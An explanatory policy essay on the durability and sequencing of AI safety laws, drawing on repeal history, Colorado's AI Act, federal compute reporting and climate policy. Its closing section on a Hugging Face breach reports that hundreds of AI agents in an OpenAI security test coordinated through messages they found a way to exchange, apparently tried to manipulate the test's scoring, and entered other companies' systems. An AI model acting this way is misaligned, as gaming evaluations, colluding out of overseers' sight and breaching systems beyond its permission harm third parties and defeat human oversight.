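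A law passed by a large majority may not last either. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which gave older Americans more protection from large medical bills, by 328–72 in the House and 86–11 in the Senate. It repealed almost all of the Act the next year. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* notes that this repeal doesn't meet all of Ragusa's conditions for a successful one. Coalition drift can't explain it, because Democrats controlled both chambers throughout and many of the same members voted for both the Act and its repeal. The Act made better-off pensioners start paying for the new benefits at once, although some of the benefits came later, and the pensioners were furious.

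### What protects a law after it passes

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with reforms that were undone. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes. New airlines then entered the market and the old ones rebuilt their networks, so restoring regulation would have been hugely disruptive. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had wide support from both parties, and removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. But few people organised to defend a simpler tax code, and over the next decade Congress eroded both parts of the deal by adding new breaks and raising the top rate.

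His cases highlight who gains from a reform, what companies have invested in it, and which institutions run it. For an AI law, this suggests looking for organised beneficiaries, money developers have already spent on compliance, and an agency with a secure budget.

The public benefits from incident reporting when an agency learns of a dangerous failure early, but few people will ever know that a report protected them, so they are unlikely to defend the rule strongly. Developers will have to spend some money on monitoring systems and staff, but after that each report costs little, so they may not bother to campaign for repeal. The 2010 tax-form rule was more vulnerable because it would have burdened huge numbers of small businesses, whereas frontier AI rules affect a handful of large companies.

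Neglect seems a more likely danger than repeal. An agency that receives reports but has no engineers to read them won't produce much that anyone wants to defend. An annual public summary would help, because journalists and safety researchers would notice if the summaries stopped.

An evaluation requirement costs more, so developers have more reason to attack it. But if it requires outside audits, it also creates an industry whose income depends on the law. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which passed the Senate 99–0 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, similarly required outside auditors to check public companies' controls over their financial reporting. It also created a board to supervise the auditors, with its own income from fees. After years of complaints about the cost, Congress exempted the smallest companies from the audit requirement in 2010 and gave many newly listed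 ones up to five years' relief in 2012, but kept it for large companies.

AI auditors would have much less political influence than accountants. If the top tier of the FRONTIER Act contains only about five companies, a few small firms could do all the licensed verification. If developers did the testing themselves, no outside industry would form, though a company that had built its release process around the tests might keep them anyway.

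Compute disclosure would be the cheapest measure for most developers, since they already know roughly how much computing power they use. They would have little reason to fight it, except to protect trade secrets, but they would also have invested too little in compliance to have much reason to defend it. It has no obvious organised beneficiaries either. Its best protection may be that other rules depend on it. For example, removing compute notifications from the EU's AI Act would make it harder to tell which models are subject to the stricter duties. A disclosure law would be much easier to repeal if no other rules used the figures.

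### Colorado rewrites its AI Act before it starts

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated the use of AI in decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 despite what he called "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session, and legislators then delayed it until 30 June 2026.

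xAI had sued to block the Act, which had not yet taken effect. In April 2026 the company and the state's attorney general asked a federal court to approve an agreement. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that xAI would wait for new rules or a new law before asking for an injunction, and the attorney general would not enforce the Act until 14 days after the court ruled on that request.

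Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will never take effect. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops the requirements to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Companies will instead have to tell consumers when an automated system materially influences an important decision, and give them more information if the decision goes against them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it too.

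The Act lost its impact assessments, which were the closest it came to an evaluation requirement, but kept its duties to inform people. California's Scott Wiener made a similar choice when he dropped audits from SB 53 and kept disclosure.

Coalition drift explains little of this, because much the same people passed the 2024 Act and later reconsidered it. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship throughout, and Robert Rodriguez, a leading sponsor of the Act, also sponsored its replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had broad support from both parties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the changes came from a bipartisan legislative committee, and also mentions federal pressure and the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

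The Act had almost none of the protections in Patashnik's cases. Because it never took effect, no consumer had used the rights it granted, and many companies could put off spending on compliance. The two-year wait, meant to give businesses time to prepare, also gave them time to lobby. A sponsor who offers a long delay to win votes should expect opponents to use it to lobby too.

Byte Back (2026) lists the Act's broad scope among the reasons it drew immediate criticism. That counts against the idea that breadth protects a law, but it is weaker evidence against package deals, because the Act was broad mainly in the number of industries it covered. It imposed duties on banks, hospitals, landlords and employers without giving any of them something they wanted in return. A package that gave each group of legislators a measure it valued might have had more defenders.

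### A reporting duty with no majority behind it

The United States has already had a form of compute disclosure, which President Biden introduced by executive order on 30 October 2023, without a vote in Congress. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports covered training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests.

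The reporting duty covered computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough links between their machines. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and estimated that it would affect no more than 15 companies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule. The duty had lasted less than 15 months. Opponents didn't need to find 60 senators or wait for a sunset date, and the companies had not yet built a routine around quarterly reports.

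A statute would have been safer, though perhaps not by as much as the difficulty of repealing one suggests. Trump couldn't have revoked it, but his Commerce Department could still have delayed the rule or ignored late reports. A hostile department has fewer opportunities to do this if the law itself sets the threshold, the deadline and the contents of the report. If state attorneys general can also sue, as the FRONTIER Act allows, enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the president.

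### A popular law reaches its sunset

Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 an end date of 30 September 2025. The law should have been easy to renew, because it had wide support in Congress, companies valued its legal protection, and security teams had used it for almost a decade.

Senators from both parties proposed a ten-year renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, held it up. He wanted limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accused of helping to suppress lawful speech online. Supporters then tried to extend the law through a temporary spending bill, but the parties couldn't agree on government funding, for unrelated reasons.

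The Act therefore lapsed on 1 October, when the government shut down. A spending law revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days while Congress argued over the next funding package, which became law on 3 February and extended the Act to 30 September 2026.

This law had the organised beneficiaries and established routines that should protect a law, but its sunset clause let opponents win by delaying renewal, without having to win a vote against it. Spending bills saved the Act twice, but they also made it depend on disputes unrelated to cybersecurity. A sponsor who puts an AI duty in a must-pass bill might therefore want to make the duty permanent, even if she has to accept a weaker one in return.

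Regular review of AI rules still makes sense, since a compute threshold can become outdated within a few years. Congress could require a public review or let an agency update the threshold within limits, and the duty would stay in force if nobody acted. The June 2026 draft took the riskier course of letting its audits and its preemption clause expire together. The history of the cyber law suggests that one well-placed senator could have let both lapse.

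### How much can the AI laws show so far?

California's SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. If each law had a 5% risk of repeal per year, the chance that all three would survive their first year would be 86%. If the risk were 20%, the chance would still be 51%. Their surviving a year would therefore be weak evidence that they are safe from repeal.

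The laws also share many risks. One court decision or federal preemption clause could end duties in all three states at once, so the laws don't provide three independent tests. A study that counts amendments as failures would also record an early failure for New York's RAISE Act, although the amendments were part of the deal that made it law.

Colorado's Act is the clearest failure among the broad state AI laws, but it regulated different companies and harms from the frontier laws. There is also no narrow law passed at the same time on the same subject to compare it with. If Ragusa's pattern for landmark federal laws also holds for the states, the risk to SB 53 will keep rising until about 2035.

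## Does a narrow first law help or hinder the next one?

A state that has passed an incident-reporting law may want to require evaluations a few years later. The first law could help, because officials would have reports of what goes wrong and staff who understand the subject, and some companies might profit from wider rules. It could also get in the way, because voters may think the problem is solved, leaders may not want to spend more floor time on it, and opponents can argue for waiting to see how the first law works.

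AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured either effect. Most of the evidence comes from climate policy, where governments have passed laws in stages for decades.

### How governments built up climate policy in stages

Many economists think the cheapest way to cut emissions is a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit. But a carbon price is hard to pass because its costs are easy to see. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) points out that California and the European Union mostly started with an easier step, supporting clean technology, and added a direct carbon price later. The early support made emission cuts cheaper and created companies with an interest in stricter policy.

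Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, describe four obstacles that an early policy can remove, with examples from Germany and California. (The journal version is *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018).)

- **Cost:** In 2000, German solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Germany guaranteed producers a market, the industry learned to build more cheaply, and the government later raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%.
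- **Organised opposition:** Germany's subsidies also went to new manufacturers and investors, who became a strong lobby for the policy. In California, clean-energy companies helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have gutted the state's climate law.
- **Weak institutions:** California gave climate policy to its Air Resources Board, which already had decades of technical experience with air pollution.
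- **Free riding:** A state that cuts emissions alone pays the full cost and shares the benefit. California repeatedly set stricter vehicle standards, which other states could copy, and federal standards then caught up.

To help the next policy, the early one has to build a coalition that wants more, bring costs down, and avoid lock-in, where the first policy hinders a better one. Germany had trouble with costs and lock-in. The surcharge that paid for its renewable energy subsidies rose by almost half between 2012 and 2013, and the government had to reform the scheme after public criticism. Pahle and colleagues also cite anecdotal evidence that German renewable companies now oppose a stricter carbon price that would replace their subsidies.

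The evidence that one step caused the next is fairly weak. Pahle and colleagues explain that a researcher would have to show that an obstacle existed, how the earlier policy removed it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard and present their conclusions as hypotheses. They also chose two of the world's most advanced jurisdictions on climate, so their cases don't include places where the first step wasn't followed by a stricter one.

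The United States may be such a place. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy without a carbon price. Its supporters could hope for what Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls a "green spiral", in which a growing industry provides political support for more ambitious policy. But the Roosevelt Institute (2025) describes experience with the Act as mixed, and reports that some former Biden officials want to return to carbon pricing to make up for its weaknesses. Congress ended or shortened many of the tax credits in July 2025, before any penalties had followed.

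Even a successful first law may not reduce how much the next one has to do. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, simulated American policies that begin with subsidies and found that they still need penalties of a similar size later. Peng, in *What About Emissions?*, concludes that subsidies are not enough but can be the right place to start.

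### How an easy option can weaken support for a hard one

In 2019 a team of behavioural scientists published six experiments on a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge, a much milder kind of policy that changes behaviour at almost no cost. The nudge was to give households renewable electricity unless they opted out.

In the first three experiments, some people could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The later experiments mainly varied which policy people considered first.

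| Experiment | People | Support for the tax alone, or asked first | Support with the nudge available, or asked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 2, mild wording | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 2, costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 3, costs stressed | 802 | 45% | 26% |
| 4 | 1,208 | 61% | 43% |
| 5, public policy graduates | 641 | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | 757 | 70% | 60% |

(About half the people in experiments 3 to 5 saw a pension policy in place of one or both energy policies.)

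The drops in experiments 2 and 6 were small enough to be due to chance, but every result was in the same direction, and the combined effect is clear. Policy experience didn't seem to prevent the drop. More than half of the graduates in experiment 5 had held a job in which they influenced public policy, and their support still fell by 17 points.

The effect depended on the two policies addressing the same problem. Pairing the carbon tax with a nudge about pension saving left support for the tax at about 44%, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the energy nudge, which averaged 86% in experiment 4 whatever the order.

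Either of two explanations removed the effect in experiment 6. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would cut emissions, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%. When they explained instead that the tax revenue could lower other taxes, it rose to 73%. Neither explanation made the nudge less popular. The researchers concluded that the nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

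Survey participants made these hypothetical choices within minutes, so the experiments don't show how adopting a real nudge would affect support for the tax a year later. They also don't show what would happen if both policies came in a single bill, because participants who could have both could also accept one and reject the other.

The effect may also be weaker for AI rules. A carbon tax raises household bills, which gives voters a personal reason to prefer an easier option. Outside audits would mostly cost a handful of AI companies. But those companies have the same reason to prefer incident reporting, and they can lobby legislators to require nothing more.

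### What each measure would tell legislators about the next

Incident reports could show legislators whether to require evaluations, and what kind. Suppose an agency receives twelve reports in two years. Nine concern models that the developer was still using only internally, which would be a good argument for testing models before internal use, since a test just before release would come too late. In seven cases the developer's own tests had missed the problem, which would be an argument for outside evaluators.

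The reports could also weaken the case for the next law. If most of them described stolen model weights, legislators would do better to write security rules instead. The reports would also tell an agency only what the form asks for. A report under the FRONTIER Act would show whether the incident involved internal use, but not whether the developer's tests had missed it, unless the Under Secretary added that question.

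A lack of reports is harder to interpret. If serious incidents happen once a year on average, and developers notice and report half of them, the chance of a year with no reports is about 61%. Opponents of evaluations could cite such a year as evidence that the models are safe, although it would be very weak evidence.

Compute disclosure would help legislators decide which companies to cover. If 30 companies disclosed their largest training runs, legislators might learn that four had passed 10²⁶ operations and that lowering an evaluation threshold from there to 10²⁵ would add another eleven. An agency could also use the disclosures to find large developers that never file an incident report, and ask them why.

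But training compute doesn't measure danger directly. A smaller model might cause a serious incident, and legislators would want to know about it before setting a threshold for evaluations. If the reporting law used the same 10²⁶ threshold, its reports could never show that the threshold was too high.

Building up therefore seems to work best with compute disclosure first, incident reporting next and evaluations last. Each step burdens developers more than the one before and gives legislators information for the next. This order also suits members like those in bloc B, who supported evaluations only if disclosure was law.

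But this order differs from what California and Germany did, because their early policies paid companies that later lobbied for more, and neither disclosure nor incident reporting pays anyone much. Public money for people who evaluate AI models would be a closer equivalent. The House Science Committee's bill on training such people would provide some, as would the June 2026 draft, which, according to LawAI, authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators who built their businesses on this funding would have a commercial reason to support a law requiring evaluations.

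Auditors could also help lock in the first law's approach. Those who earn a living by checking whether companies follow their own standards, as in Illinois, might oppose a later law that required a different licence and harder technical work.

The crowding-out experiments support the opposite order, passing the evaluation requirement before opponents have a milder law to point to. Incident reporting would probably remain popular afterwards, as the nudge did. But the evaluation bill could fail after using up a year of legislative time and leave the state with neither law, a risk the survey participants did not face.

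A sponsor who has to start with incident reporting could still use the remedy from experiment 6 by telling voters plainly that a report is filed after something has gone wrong and doesn't by itself make a model safer.

### The order legislatures have followed

California and New York started by requiring incident reporting and published safety frameworks. Illinois then passed both requirements and added outside audits. The June draft in Congress also added audits to reporting duties, which LawAI compares to those in California and New York.

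This looks like one law building on another, except that different legislatures passed them. The test that Pahle and colleagues propose is partly met, because the Illinois audits rely on frameworks that developers already publish. But California legislators had voted for audits in 2024, before any state had a reporting law, so Illinois legislators might have wanted them anyway. Incident data can't explain the Illinois vote either, since California's first public summary of its reports isn't due until January 2027. No state has yet required incident reporting, studied the results, and then required evaluations.

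Compute disclosure came first only under President Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked it before Congress could use the reports to write anything.

No legislature has followed the order that the crowding-out experiments support. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has not become law, would do so because it starts with testing by the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update, a company that skipped the tests would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day and could not release its model.

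Even a mild first law can be hard to pass. Utah's HB 286 would have required mainly safety plans and incident reports from large developers, and it failed after the White House opposed it. Opponents who expect a narrow law to lead to broader ones have good reason to fight it as hard as they would a broad one.

| Claim | Observed for AI | Inferred from climate policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first law makes the next one easier | Illinois added audits after two other states had passed reporting, but nobody has shown that their laws caused this | policies in Germany and California became stricter in stages |
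| A first law creates companies that want more rules | not yet; the Illinois audits start in 2028 | renewable companies lobbied for the policies that supported them |
| A mild law weakens support for a strict one | nobody has tested this | support for a carbon tax fell by about 8 to 19 points in surveys |
| A first law blocks a better one | no clear case yet | some German renewable companies appear to oppose a stricter carbon price |

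### What Congress did after the Hugging Face breach

A serious incident could change whether it makes sense to start with a narrow law. Voters may no longer accept a mild law as enough, and opponents can no longer argue that nothing has gone wrong yet. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is the first real test in Congress of whether an incident has this effect.

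Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) summarises what investigators found. The attack began during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, for which it had reduced the safeguards, and mainly involved an unreleased research model. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to manipulate the test's scoring.

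| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| late June | Nathaniel Moran introduces the AI Incident Reporting Act |
| 13 July | date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were involved |
| 23 July | sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act and announce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 10 August | members of Congress ask OpenAI for more information |
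| 10 September | news breaks of Josh Hawley's Senate investigation |
| 30 September | a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |
| 19 November | Lori Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act |

The main bills were drafted before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, though the breach gave their sponsors a much better argument for them. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) dates Moran's reporting bill to late June, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft of the shutdown bill came three days before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft.

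It also produced new proposals. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add explicit rules on containment, meaning how developers keep a model inside its test environment. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he hoped for a committee vote in September. At the hearing, Hawley argued that developers should be liable for damage their systems cause. Trahan's November outline would expand incident reporting.

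An advocacy group went to court instead. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a lawsuit in California the day before the hearing, asking for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

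The details of the breach also exposed a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* warns that it might not qualify for a shutdown order under the bill it helped spur. Incident reports are supposed to reveal such gaps, but legislators learned of this one from public disclosures. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's public policy manager, said at the event where Subramanyam spoke that the field needs "better standardized disclosure".

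By 4 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The September committee vote that Subramanyam wanted never took place. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) had already said that a safety law before the November election might be a remote possibility.

Attention lasted much longer than a news cycle. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported Hawley's investigation seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) shows that other senators were questioning the company too. The hearing came almost three weeks later, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify. In late November, Ted Lieu was still pressing for a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the Congress ended.

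Crowell & Moring cite a November exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres. Many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills.

It is too early to say that the breach had no effect on the law. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress took ten months to pass a law requiring cyberattacks to be reported.

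So far, the breach hasn't helped the narrow approach more than the broad one. Moran's narrow bill on incident reporting was already available and still didn't pass. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors responded by proposing to add duties to it. A broader bill makes better use of public concern if it passes, but each new duty gives opponents another reason to delay it until that concern fades.
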